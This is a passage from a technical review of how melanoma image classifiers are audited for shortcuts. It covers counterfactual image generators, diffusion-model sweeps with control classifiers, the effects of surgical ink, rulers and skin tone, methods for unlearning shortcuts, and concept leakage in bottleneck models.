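When the dermatologists recorded darker surrounding skin, a classifier might have been responding to lesion size, lighting or the patient's skin tone. In some pairs the generator darkened only the skin next to the lesion, which in effect made the lesion larger. In others it darkened shadows or all the skin.

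Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version looked more suspicious on both image sets, although other classifiers were more accurate at detecting melanoma. A classifier can therefore respond to the same visible changes as dermatologists without being the best at diagnosis. ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance on dermoscopic images.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

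DeGrave and colleagues checked the pinkness finding by editing the photographs without a generator. They shifted the overall colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by the same amount in different directions around a colour wheel, then measured how the scores changed. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, consistent with the counterfactual images. Because the edit changed the colour of both the lesion and the skin, the result supports the view that the classifiers respond to the colour balance of the whole picture.

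This is good evidence for one finding, but it doesn't validate the others. The researchers knew of no reliable way to add or remove an atypical pigment network without changing other features, so they could not run the same check for it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) later tried the check with brightness, but the results varied considerably with how he changed it. It is therefore still unclear how much the classifiers respond to skin tone rather than exposure.

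### Why the counts can mislead

Most of these problems come from the generator or from the people reading its images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual image ideally change only one concept. The generators in this audit were not required to do this, so a malignant version could be darker, have more colours and show a blue-white veil at once. Even if all three changes helped raise the score, comparing the pair of images doesn't show how much each contributed or whether one mattered only in combination with another.

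The generator may also make some changes more readily than others. Its design resembles CycleGAN, an image-conversion network that handles large changes of shape poorly. DeGrave warns that his generators may therefore be less likely to change a lesion's size. If a classifier responded to both diameter and darkness, the generator could reach the target score by changing darkness alone. The same problem could apply to asymmetry, so its absence from the top ten differences is not good evidence that the classifiers didn't use it.

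Dermatologists can record only what they notice and can describe. A network may use a fine texture that has no name, or one that people can't see. Sutures and coloured patches were rare in the images, so the audit provides little information about them. The two readers usually agreed on which features differed and in which direction, but one sometimes noted a feature much more often than the other.

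How often a feature changes is also a poor measure of how strongly it affects the score. To move a score from 0.05 to 0.95, the generator has to raise the log-odds by about 5.9. Suppose a barely visible step in pinkness raises one classifier's log-odds by 2 and another's by 6. The generator needs about three steps for the first classifier and one for the second. Readers will notice the pinkness more often with the first classifier, although the second is three times as sensitive to it.

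Readers noted a change in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, where one version was pinker in 42% of pairs. But the largest average change in score from the colour shifts was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm.

A newer kind of generator, the diffusion model, learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) uses one model both to classify images and to generate counterfactuals. The model chooses the diagnosis that lets it reconstruct the image with the least error, so no separate generator is needed. But in the paper's example of a melanoma made to look healthy, both colour and intensity changed, so it is unclear which mattered. The method also can't audit an existing conventional classifier.

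### Testing an audit against a known answer

A realistic pigment network is harder to paste into an image as a control than a green square. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) instead trained control classifiers to recognise particular dermoscopic features, then checked whether their audit could identify the feature each control had been trained on.

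Unlike DeGrave's audit, theirs uses the same generated images for every classifier and has no dermatologist read them. The diffusion model has seven adjustable settings, one for each feature in the 7-point checklist. The researchers raise one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six and the starting noise fixed, then measure the change in the classifier's log-odds. They call this a sweep.

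Rahman and colleagues trained the diffusion model on images from the 2020 ISIC competition. These images have no expert labels for the features, so the labels were estimated by a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named features before giving a diagnosis. A second labelling model, trained separately, checked the generated images, but both labelling models were trained on the same expert labels from Derm7pt.

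Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the first generated images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The average colour of the starting noise caused this, and correcting it reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Without this colour check, a classifier's response to strange colours could have been mistaken for a response to a clinical feature.

The settings were also imperfect. Only four of them (pigment network, blood vessels, patches of pigment and signs of regression) raised the second model's measure of their own feature more than any other setting did. The settings for blue-white veil, streaks, and dots and globules did not. Even the four better settings changed other features. Raising the setting for patches of pigment increased the measure of patches by 3.2 standard deviations and the measure of blue-white veil by 7.2, so a response to that sweep cannot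 be attributed to patches alone.

### How the first positive control failed

Rahman and colleagues first trained two positive controls, one for patches of pigment and one for blue-white veil. Each learned to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimated labels for its feature from the quarter with the lowest. The audit identified patches of pigment for the first control but not the veil for the second.

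The main cause was the control. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a clear veil (an estimated veil label of at least 0.5), so the high and low groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and 1.12 in pigment network. The classifier meant to detect the veil could therefore separate the groups better by using other features. The sweeps for blood vessels and patches of pigment each raised its log-odds by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil sweep. The weak veil setting may also have contributed.

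Concept activation vectors appeared to identify the veil correctly when tested on the same control. But their example images were chosen using the same estimated labels as the control's training images, so both sets contained the same mixture of features, and a control with this flaw can make a method look better than it is.

For the next controls, the researchers paired images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six and had the same melanoma diagnosis. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen feature and by no more than 0.158 in any other. For each of the four features with usable settings, they trained four controls: three convolutional networks with different random starting points and one network of another design.

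### The eight decision rules

Rahman and colleagues wrote each decision rule into their code before running its test. The sweeps started from four profiles (sets of feature values), two based on real images and two on artificial extremes.

| Rule | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original controls | Each control's own feature has the largest positive, significant effect in at least three of four profiles, and a negative control trained on shuffled melanoma labels responds less than a quarter as much as a typical melanoma classifier | Failed, because the veil control passed in no profile |
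| 2. Matched controls | The chosen feature has the largest positive, significant effect in at least three of four profiles | 16 of 16 controls passed |
| 3. Each feature | At least three of its four matched controls pass | All four features passed |
| 4. Second set of labels | Rules 2 and 3 hold for new controls labelled by the second model | 12 of 12 controls passed for three features, but regression had too few pairs to test |
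| 5. Comparison with shuffled labels | A feature's average effect on six melanoma classifiers exceeds the 95th percentile for 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels | Patches of pigment, regression and blood vessels passed, but pigment network did not |
| 6. Retraining | The effect of patches of pigment is clearly positive in at least 12 of 15 melanoma classifiers and is the largest on average | Passed, with 15 of 15 clearly positive |
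| 7. Other training images | The effect of patches of pigment is clearly positive in at least five of six classifiers trained on HAM10000 and is the largest on average | Passed, with six of six clearly positive |
| 8. Expert labels | Compare the labelling model with experts on PH2, with no pass mark | AUC from 0.58 to 0.92, depending on the feature |

The researchers wrote rules 2 to 4 after the first audit failed, and they did not register any of the rules with an outside body. The four controls for a feature also used the same image pairs, so passing all four does not count as four independent confirmations. Even so, the second set of labels makes it less likely that the audit passed only because its generator and controls shared labelling errors.

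Other methods found the matched features less reliably or were harder to judge. Concept activation vectors passed on 11 of the 16 controls with the researchers' own software and on none of the three tested with a standard package. In some layers the gradient was the same for every image, so each TCAV score had to be 0 or 1. A regression of the classifiers' scores on the measured features identified the target in all 16 controls, but this was an easy test because the matching had removed most of the correlations that can mislead such a regression.

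### What a classifier trained on shuffled labels can show

The negative control easily passed its part of rule 1. Its largest effect was 0.091, which is 0.023 times the typical effect of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But its scores barely varied on any images. When Rahman and colleagues divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its log-odds on real images, the ratio rose from 0.023 to 0.47, above the limit of 0.25.

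They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, which removed any real link between the images and melanoma. The effect was still positive and significant in 13% of the combinations of classifier, feature and profile. Under the ranking rule, four of the 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels would have qualified as controls for patches of pigment. A sweep can therefore have a significant effect, and even the largest effect, in a network that has learned nothing useful about melanoma.

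A better measure is the gap between the chosen feature's effect and the largest other effect, divided by the spread of the classifier's scores. This measure separated all 16 matched controls for pigment network and blood vessels from every shuffled classifier, along with seven of the eight controls for patches of pigment. The regression controls had gaps close to zero, so their passes under the earlier rules are weak evidence. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new controls.

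### When a negative result counts

The table compares the matched controls with the average effect of each sweep on the six melanoma classifiers that Rahman and colleagues tested first.

| Feature | Matched controls passed, both sets of labels | Average change in melanoma log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of pigment | 8 of 8 | +2.77 |
| Signs of regression | 4 of 4, with the first set only | +2.17 |
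| Blood vessels | 8 of 8 | +0.29 |
| Pigment network | 8 of 8 | +0.05 |

The effect of pigment patches is the best supported. Across all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC images, it averaged +3.12, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23. It stayed positive in sweeps where patches increased more than any other measured feature, so the accompanying veil probably doesn't account for all of it. The regression effect was much weaker in classifiers trained on HAM10000, where it was clearly positive in only one of six.

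The same sweep produced large effects in control classifiers trained to recognise pigment network, so the near-zero result for that feature makes a strong, simple dependence on the network setting less likely. But it doesn't establish that the melanoma classifiers ignore atypical networks. On PH2, the second labelling model barely separated atypical networks from typical ones, with an AUC of 0.58. If the sweep added both typical and atypical networks, their opposite effects on the melanoma score could cancel out. No dermatologist checked whether the generated networks looked atypical.

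The classifiers may depend on blood vessels even if the sweep's total effect is small, because changes in other features can offset the effect of vessels. The researchers estimated how much each measured change contributed to the sweep's effect. The increase in vessels added between 0.40 and 1.25 to the log-odds, while accompanying decreases in other features subtracted between 0.12 and 0.77. These estimates are rough, because the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses.

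A control is trained to detect one feature, while an ordinary melanoma classifier may use that feature as one weak clue among many. An audit could therefore detect the control's dependence on the feature but miss the melanoma classifier's. Auditors could train controls whose labels depend only partly on the feature to find the weakest dependence that the method can detect. A control may also use something that occurs with its intended feature, because auditors know what it was trained to detect but not exactly how it does so.

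The value of a negative result depends on how often the audit finds a feature that a classifier uses. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier uses asymmetry, and the audit reports asymmetry in 10% of classifiers that don't use it. If the audit detects 90% of those that do, a negative result lowers the probability to 10%. If it detects 20%, the probability falls only to 47%.

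Neither audit measured this detection rate for asymmetry, border irregularity or diameter. Rahman's controls cover features from the 7-point checklist, which omits all three, and DeGrave's study had no positive control for them. To interpret the missing asymmetry in DeGrave's counts, an auditor would need to train a classifier on symmetric and asymmetric lesions matched for size, colour and diagnosis, train a new generator against it, and see whether dermatologists noticed asymmetry in the image pairs. This could take another month of computing for each control, whereas Rahman's method can reuse one set of generated images. But Rahman's images are only 128 pixels wide, so they may lose the small border notches and fine structures that an auditor wants to test.

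## Finding features the model uses that no clinical rule contains

A classifier can pass every test of the ABCDE criteria and still rely on something no doctor would accept as evidence. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of melanoma as −2, plus 0.7 for each point of asymmetry, plus 1.5 if there is pen ink on the skin. One more point of asymmetry doubles the odds with or without ink, so an audit would correctly find that the model uses asymmetry in the right direction. But for a mole with one point of asymmetry, ink raises the predicted probability of melanoma from 21% to 55%, which is enough to change the classification to melanoma at a 50% cut-off.

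An audit limited to the clinical rules would miss the model's reliance on ink, because neither rule includes it. The auditor has to test for other features separately, starting with those that have caused problems before.

### How an irrelevant feature comes to predict a diagnosis

Many shortcuts come from what people do to the skin before photographing it. Dermatologists often draw on a lesion they plan to biopsy, for example, so ink tends to appear beside cancers. Others come from the equipment. A dermatoscope can darken the corners of an image, and *CAMEO* points out that the shape of the dark ring differs between devices and therefore between clinics. If one clinic supplies mostly melanomas and another mostly moles, a network can use the ring to identify the clinic and predict the diagnosis from that.

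| Feature | How it can become a clue to the diagnosis | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | Dermatologists mark lesions for biopsy | False alarms on marked moles |
| Ruler or scale bar | Doctors measure lesions that worry them | False alarms on measured moles |
| Coloured patches | One large study put stickers beside children's moles | Missed melanomas beside a sticker |
| Dark corners | They reveal the device, and so the clinic | Depends on which clinics supplied the melanomas |
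| Hair | It varies with age, sex and body site | Depends on the training images |
| Skin tone | The collection shows one diagnosis more often on lighter skin | Different error rates for different skin tones |
| Camera or hospital | Some sources supply a higher share of melanomas | Errors in either direction at a new hospital |

Earlier tests pointed to several of these features. Reimers and colleagues' tests flagged a dependence on coloured patches, age and skin colour in most of the outputs they examined, and the dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study noticed differences in hair and the surrounding skin.

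Skin tone is harder to judge than ink because melanoma is more common in people with light skin. A model that gave lower scores to patients with darker skin would be using a real risk factor, but it would also be more likely to miss melanomas in those patients. It would not be following the ABCDE criteria, which describe only the lesion.

### Measuring the link in the training data

For each feature the model is suspected of using, the auditor counts how often it appears with each diagnosis in the training images. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in the 2019 ISIC images, and of 0.16 between camera reflections and benign keratoses. Bissoto and colleagues describe the correlations in their hand-labelled images as modest.

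A correlation can be small because the feature is rare. For example, if 48 of 800 benign images and none of 200 melanoma images contain a coloured patch, the correlation between patches and melanoma is only −0.11, even though every lesion with a patch is benign. A network that learned this pattern would gain little overall accuracy but could miss a melanoma photographed beside a patch. The auditor should therefore report how many images of each diagnosis contain the feature, as well as the correlation.

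We can safely assume that a network can detect common artefacts such as rulers, patches and gel bubbles. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise each of seven artefacts, and the AUC ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches. With 90% of each picture covered, the AUC was still 0.881 for rulers and 0.979 for patches. However, when they tested the ruler network on images from a dermoscopy teaching atlas, its AUC fell to 0.703. Rulers may look different from one collection to another, so a classifier's response to one kind of ruler may not apply to another kind.

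### The same lesion with and without the artefact

If a feature is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, the network could have learned to use it. To check whether it did, the auditor can compare the network's outputs for two pictures of the same lesion that differ only in that feature.

Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University tested how surgical ink affects a classifier in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The classifier was a commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

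| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms but lowered the AUC by only 0.047. The AUC depends on how the model ranks the lesions, and ink on every lesion can raise all the scores without changing their order much. The higher scores still pushed many moles over the fixed cut-off. The AUC may also understate the problem in a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, because the model would have to rank marked moles against unmarked melanomas, and the marked set has no unmarked lesions.

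Cropping gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked, so it probably did more than remove the ink. It also enlarges the lesion in the picture and removes other background. Comparing the unmarked and marked pictures therefore gives better evidence about ink than comparing the marked and cropped ones.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues then studied rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). They digitally added six scale bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, and tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. On images without a scale bar, its sensitivity was 87.0%, specificity 87.9% and AUC 0.953.

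Four of the six scale bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is hardly better than guessing. The remaining two bars caused no significant loss of specificity, so an auditor who tested only one of those would have concluded that rulers don't affect the classifier. It's therefore worth testing every design the clinic uses.

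A ruler added to an image could affect the score because of how it was pasted in, not because it is a ruler. According to *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a study of ways to remove these biases, Winkler's group checked for this and found no significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones. An auditor who adds a different artefact should make the same check, or paste in a plain strip of the same size as a control.

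Neither of Winkler's studies found a loss of sensitivity, but 23 melanomas are too few to rule one out. If an artefact caused a classifier to miss one extra melanoma in 20, a set of 23 would have a 31% chance of showing no extra misses. With 59 melanomas, the chance falls to about 5%. Sample size matters most for features such as coloured patches, which push scores towards a benign diagnosis.

The auditor should also remove artefacts such as rulers from images that already contain them, to measure how many of the model's current predictions depend on these artefacts. Adding a ruler measures only how far it can move a score.

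### Testing several artefacts at once

Making matched pairs for every suspected feature takes time. ICON decomposition instead uses ordinary images labelled for several artefacts, and estimates how much of the activity in each layer of a network is associated with each artefact. It requires access to the network's internal activity and a few hundred labelled images. It is mainly meant to avoid a problem with concept activation vectors, which can point partly towards a feature that co-occurs with the intended one.

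For one layer, the method works as follows:

1. It puts the labels, including the diagnosis, and the layer's activity on a common scale.
2. It searches for a weighted combination of labels that varies as closely as possible with a weighted combination of the layer's activity.
3. It subtracts this pair of combinations from the data and searches for another, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total association.
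4. It divides the variation explained by each pair among the labels. The label with the largest weight gets everything it can explain, and each later label gets only what it adds.

Suppose that, for one pair, the melanoma label alone explains 50% of the variation, a lens artefact alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 52%. If the melanoma label has the larger weight, 50% is attributed to it and 2% to the artefact. If the artefact has the larger weight, 30% is attributed to it and 22% to the melanoma label. In both cases, 48% remains unexplained.

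Rane and colleagues tested this by adding a shortcut to an increasing share of melanoma images. They removed 795 ISIC images that showed the edge of a microscope lens, then added an artificial lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained one network at each level and audited all ten on the same test images. In the networks' final output, the lens's share of the importance given to all the labels rose from about 0% to 43%.

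The results also showed that a network can encode a feature without using it for the diagnosis. Early layers carried information about the lens even in the network trained without one, because the lens was visible in the test images, but that information faded in the later layers. In the network trained with a lens in 40% of the melanoma images, the information persisted through to the diagnosis.

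To check for false alarms, Rane and colleagues took the network trained on images without lenses and audited it on images in which lenses and melanoma had a correlation of up to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. A linear probe, which tests only whether a label can be predicted from the layer's activity, gave it up to 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training, ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the score from ordinary concept activation vectors varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the set of test images.

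The planted lens also shows how an overall accuracy figure can hide a serious shortcut. For the network trained at the 90% level, adding lenses to the test melanomas raised balanced accuracy by 7.0 percentage points. Balanced accuracy averages the share of cases the network recognises in each diagnosis. Only melanoma images received a lens, so the whole gain came from melanoma. If the average covers all nine diagnoses in the data, the share of melanomas recognised must have risen by about 63 percentage points.

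The rule for dividing shared variation reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut. If nearly all melanomas and few moles had a ruler beside them, rulers and melanoma would explain much the same variation, and ICON could attribute almost all of it to melanoma. The test with rising strength largely avoided this problem because only 10% of the melanomas in its audit images had a lens. An auditor should choose images in which the suspected feature and the diagnosis overlap as little as possible.

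ICON can also underestimate a feature that the network encodes in a complicated, non-linear way, and it cannot find a feature that nobody has labelled. A large unexplained share suggests that the list may be missing a feature but does not identify it. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming any suspected feature with a separate test.

### Searching beyond the list

Visual concept ranking is a method for finding unexpected features by testing thousands of words. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that take both text and images as input and answer in text. They asked each model whether a lesion in a clinical photograph was benign or malignant.

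The search starts with the 20,000 most common English words and a list of dermatology terms. A separate image-text model scores how well each word fits each photograph. The software uses these scores to build a concept activation vector for each word, then calculates how fast the probability of the answer "malignant" changes along that vector. Testing this many words at a 5% significance threshold would produce about 1,000 false positives, so Janizek and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of words. But they calculate significance from repeated samples of the same photographs, and taking more samples lowers the p-value without adding any patients, so the ranked words are best treated as candidates for further testing.

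The researchers first tested the method on artificial images for which they could measure the true effect of each feature. It worked for six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green, but failed for position in the image. In a harder test, a feature that counted against an answer during training appeared alongside that answer in the audit images. The method found the correct direction in 92% of trials, while a simpler method that compared word scores with the model's answers did so in 18%.

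On skin images, the words that raised the probability of malignancy included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a term for small bleeds under the skin. The photographs that best matched the vectors for these words showed blue or purple ink. Someone who read only the words might have concluded that the model was responding to bleeding.

The effect of the ink seemed to depend on both the patient's skin and the prompt. In OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the ink-related words were significant for the darkest skin types, V and VI, whether or not the prompt included example cases. For the lightest types, I and II, they were significant only without examples. Janizek and colleagues tested this by adding purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin. As they expected, the dots raised the probability of malignancy in those three situations, but not for light skin when the prompt included examples.

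The same examples had improved the model's performance on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin. A prompt can make the model's accuracy look fairer while the model still uses a shortcut for the group the prompt helps. Auditors therefore need to test the exact prompt that a clinic will use. The result comes from a small open model, because the method needs access to a model's internal calculations, and it may not apply to commercial models.

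A related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of malignancy to generated pictures of faces and scalps than to pictures of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues warn that this could lead to missed cancers on those parts of the body. But the pictures differed in much more than body site. A better test would place the same lesion on each background. Heat maps would probably not have shown this clue, because it is spread across the whole picture.

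### What happens at a new clinic

A shortcut usually goes unnoticed during development because the test images come from the same clinics as the training images. Test accuracy is high, and the developers choose a cut-off that suits those images. That cut-off may not suit a clinic with different habits that later starts using the model.

If the clinic marks every lesion with ink before photographing it, the classifier will mistake more benign moles for melanoma. At the specificities in Winkler's ink study, it would raise 159 false alarms per 1,000 unmarked moles and 542 per 1,000 marked ones. Some of the patients with false alarms would have an unnecessary biopsy.

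If the clinic never uses ink, the model can instead miss melanomas. Suppose ink multiplies a model's predicted odds of melanoma by 4, and a melanoma scores 60% with ink beside it. Without the ink, the same melanoma scores 27%, so it would be missed at a cut-off of 50%.

Several studies have found that classifiers do worse on images from sources they weren't trained on. Bolelli and colleagues trained networks on ISIC images, and the networks' AUC was about 0.17 lower on images from a hospital in Modena. The drop was much smaller in Bissoto and colleagues' experiments, from 0.863 on ISIC images to 0.835 on the teaching atlas. Neither result proves that a shortcut caused the drop, because the patients, lesions and lighting also changed.

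The auditor can separate these causes by repeating the matched-pair test on images from the new clinic and checking whether ink or a ruler still changes the scores. A harsher test is the "trap set" of Bissoto and colleagues, who divided their images so that artefacts were strongly linked to diagnosis in training and linked the opposite way in the test. An Inception-v4 network trained on such a set had an AUC of 0.526 on the trap images, compared with 0.785 on the atlas. The trap exaggerates the links, so it shows how badly a network can fail when it learns them, but not how often an ordinary classifier will fail.

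The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. *CAMEO* describes a network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions from HAM10000, a dataset that mostly shows light skin. The network correctly classified 84.8% of 342 HAM10000 test images but only 64.0% of 100 ISIC images of dark skin. Half the images in each test set were melanomas. However, a second network, trained on the full, unbalanced HAM10000 dataset, did better on the dark-skin images (82.0%) than on the HAM10000 test images (74.3%). The dark-skin images also came from different clinics, so skin tone may explain only part of the first network's lower accuracy on them.

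The researchers found that 37 of the 100 dark-skin images were statistically unlike the training data. The first network was right on 81.0% of the other 63 images, but on only about 13 of those 37. The researchers argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for images so different from those it learned from. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the cause of the errors, but a patient whose photograph is unlike the training data still receives a diagnosis.

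They also tested skin tone more directly by cutting out 150 lesions and placing each on six artificial skin backgrounds, from light to dark. The first network changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of these pictures. In one case, a darker background raised the melanoma probability of a benign lesion from 46% to 90%. The cut-outs were rough (their average intersection over union with doctors' outlines was 0.42), so some of the changes may have come from losing part of the lesion.

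An auditor who compares skin tones should report missed melanomas and false alarms separately, because a model could have the same accuracy in two groups while missing far more cancers in one. Skin types recorded by a doctor are safer to use than skin tones measured from the pixels. *CAMEO* tried a standard formula for measuring tone but abandoned it because many of the images it classed as dark were darkened by shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

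### Training a shortcut away

The simplest fix is to keep artefacts out of the images a classifier will analyse, as both of Winkler's studies recommend. *Skin Deep Unlearning* argues that changing every dermatologist's habits is unrealistic, and that cropping out ink takes an experienced dermatologist's time. Keeping artefacts out of new images also doesn't remove those already in the training images.

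Rieger, Singh and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. Someone marks the irrelevant region, such as a coloured patch. During training, the software estimates how much that region contributes to each prediction and adds a penalty for that contribution, which encourages the network to rely less on the patch. This works only for a shortcut that someone has noticed and can outline, so it would not suit a colour cast over the whole picture. The estimate also has to be accurate, or the network may lower the penalty while still using the patch.

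Other researchers try to remove information about the artefact from the network's internal activity. They attach a second classifier that uses this activity to detect the artefact, such as a ruler. They then train the network to predict the diagnosis while making the second classifier fail. Learning Not to Learn does this by reversing the second classifier's training signal before passing it back to the network. Turning a Blind Eye instead pushes the second classifier's outputs towards equal probabilities.

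Bissoto and colleagues applied Learning Not to Learn to seven artefacts at once. The table gives the AUC of a ResNet-18 on their trap set and on two kinds of image from the teaching atlas.

| Training | Trap set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Same average background in every image | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |

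The method helped a little on the atlas, but on the trap set the network was still close to guessing. Replacing the background did better on the trap set but slightly worse than ordinary training on the atlas. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are not ready. They think the artefacts and the diagnosis are too entangled in the network's activity, and that replacing the background can't remove hair, bubbles or rulers that lie over the lesion. Neither adding training images nor making the second classifiers deeper helped.

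*Skin Deep Unlearning* criticises this experiment for using all seven second classifiers together, since one that worked badly could have spoiled the rest. Its researchers tested ink and rulers separately. To create a strong ink bias, they removed the benign training images that contained ink and duplicated the malignant images that contained it. They then tested the networks on Winkler's pairs of marked and unmarked lesions. They report that unlearning notably reduced both biases, though no single method was best at every task. Their task was easier than repairing a classifier with unknown shortcuts, because they had created the bias themselves and knew what to remove.

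Unlearning may also remove useful information. If doctors mostly measure large lesions, a network can partly predict whether a ruler is present from the lesion's size. Training it to carry no information about rulers could then weaken its use of diameter. An auditor should repeat the tests of the clinical criteria after any repair.

*CAMEO*, a newer attempt, introduces a method of the same name. The method uses heat maps to estimate where the lesion is in each training image, ignoring the upper right corner, where rulers often appear in HAM10000. It then paints artificial skin of various tones around the lesion and trains a new network on the original and repainted images together. The table compares this network with the one trained on the original balanced images.

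| Test | Original network | After *CAMEO* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 342 HAM10000 images | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Diagnoses that changed with the background | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy on 100 real images of dark skin | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| AUC on the 63 of these that resemble the training data | 0.796 | 0.676 |

The new network is much less sensitive to artificial backgrounds, but the test used the same kind of repainting as the training. On real dark skin, it classified only two more images correctly, and it ranked the more familiar images less well. Realistic skin tones were not essential, since a network trained with random colours was right on 81.6% of the pictures with swapped backgrounds, against 81.0% for *CAMEO*. An earlier version that filled each background with one flat colour scored only 56.4%, possibly because it gave the network a new shortcut.

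Passing the background test is therefore weak evidence that a repair will help patients with dark skin. Counting missed melanomas in real photographs of dark skin from several clinics would be a better test, but *CAMEO*'s dark-skin set contained only 50 melanomas.

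## Models that name the criteria themselves

Some systems report asymmetry, border or colour alongside the diagnosis. A doctor who reads "melanoma: asymmetric, four colours" will naturally assume that the listed features are the reason for the diagnosis. Whether they are depends on how the system produces the features and the diagnosis.

| Arrangement | Source of the named criteria | Source of the diagnosis |
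|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | A network predicts them from the image | A second stage calculates it from the predicted criteria alone |
| Alongside | A formula or a separate output estimates them | The network, from the image |
| Afterwards | A language model writes them into a report or answer | The network, from the image, or the language model itself |

An auditor with access to the system can check for a bottleneck by overwriting the value of a criterion. If the system calculates its diagnosis from the criteria, changing asymmetry from "present" to "absent" can change the diagnosis. Overwriting has no effect if the system only reports the criteria alongside the diagnosis, as in MelanomaNet, whose classifier does not receive the ABCDE scores.

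A concept bottleneck ties the explanation to the decision by design. But it represents each criterion as a number, and that number can also encode information other than the criterion it is named after.

### How a concept score can hide a ruler

This problem is called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model scores a single concept, asymmetry, from 0 to 1. The screen shows "asymmetric" for any score above 0.5, and the second stage diagnoses melanoma for any score above 0.8.

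| Lesion | Ruler in picture | Asymmetry score | Screen shows | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | No | 0.7 | Asymmetric | Benign |
| Asymmetric | Yes | 0.9 | Asymmetric | Melanoma |
| Symmetric | No | 0.1 | Symmetric | Benign |
| Symmetric | Yes | 0.3 | Symmetric | Benign |

The model labels asymmetry correctly every time, and it calculates the diagnosis from the asymmetry score alone. But among asymmetric lesions, the score varies with whether the photo includes a ruler, and this determines which ones the model classifies as melanoma.

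Leakage is a particular risk when developers train both stages together, because training to reduce diagnostic errors also changes how the first stage scores the concepts. If rulers help to predict the diagnosis, the first stage can learn to shift the asymmetry score slightly when a ruler is present, without making any more mistakes about asymmetry. Training the stages separately stops diagnostic errors from influencing the score, but the score may still respond to rulers if they often appear beside asymmetric lesions.

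The most direct test is to change the suspected feature while keeping the concept the same. An auditor could paste a ruler into images of 100 lesions and compare the asymmetry scores before and after. In the example, every score would rise by 0.2, although no lesion had changed shape.

An auditor with no particular feature to test for can train two simple models to predict the diagnosis, one from doctors' concept labels and the other from the system's concept scores. If their AUCs on new lesions are, say, 0.75 and 0.85, the scores contain information about the diagnosis that the labels lack. Some of this information may be legitimate, because a score can record the degree of asymmetry, which a yes-or-no label leaves out. Comparing the scores with several experts' grades of asymmetry would help separate the legitimate information from the rest.

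Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage removes the leak in the example, since both asymmetric lesions then get a 1, but other leaks remain possible. A ruler could still push a score from 0.45 to 0.55, which changes the rounded score from 0 to 1, and a model with ten yes-or-no concepts has 1,024 possible combinations that could carry other information. But a leak of this kind marks a feature as present when it isn't, and a doctor can see that.

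### A classifier that counts melanoma features

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024), describes a system close to a pure bottleneck. A network trained on the dermatologists' labels for part of HAM10000, described earlier, first predicts which characteristics a lesion has. The system then diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of ten melanoma characteristics. Chanda and colleagues chose two because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The rule resembles the 7-point checklist, which also requires at least two signs because no single sign scores the usual threshold of three points.

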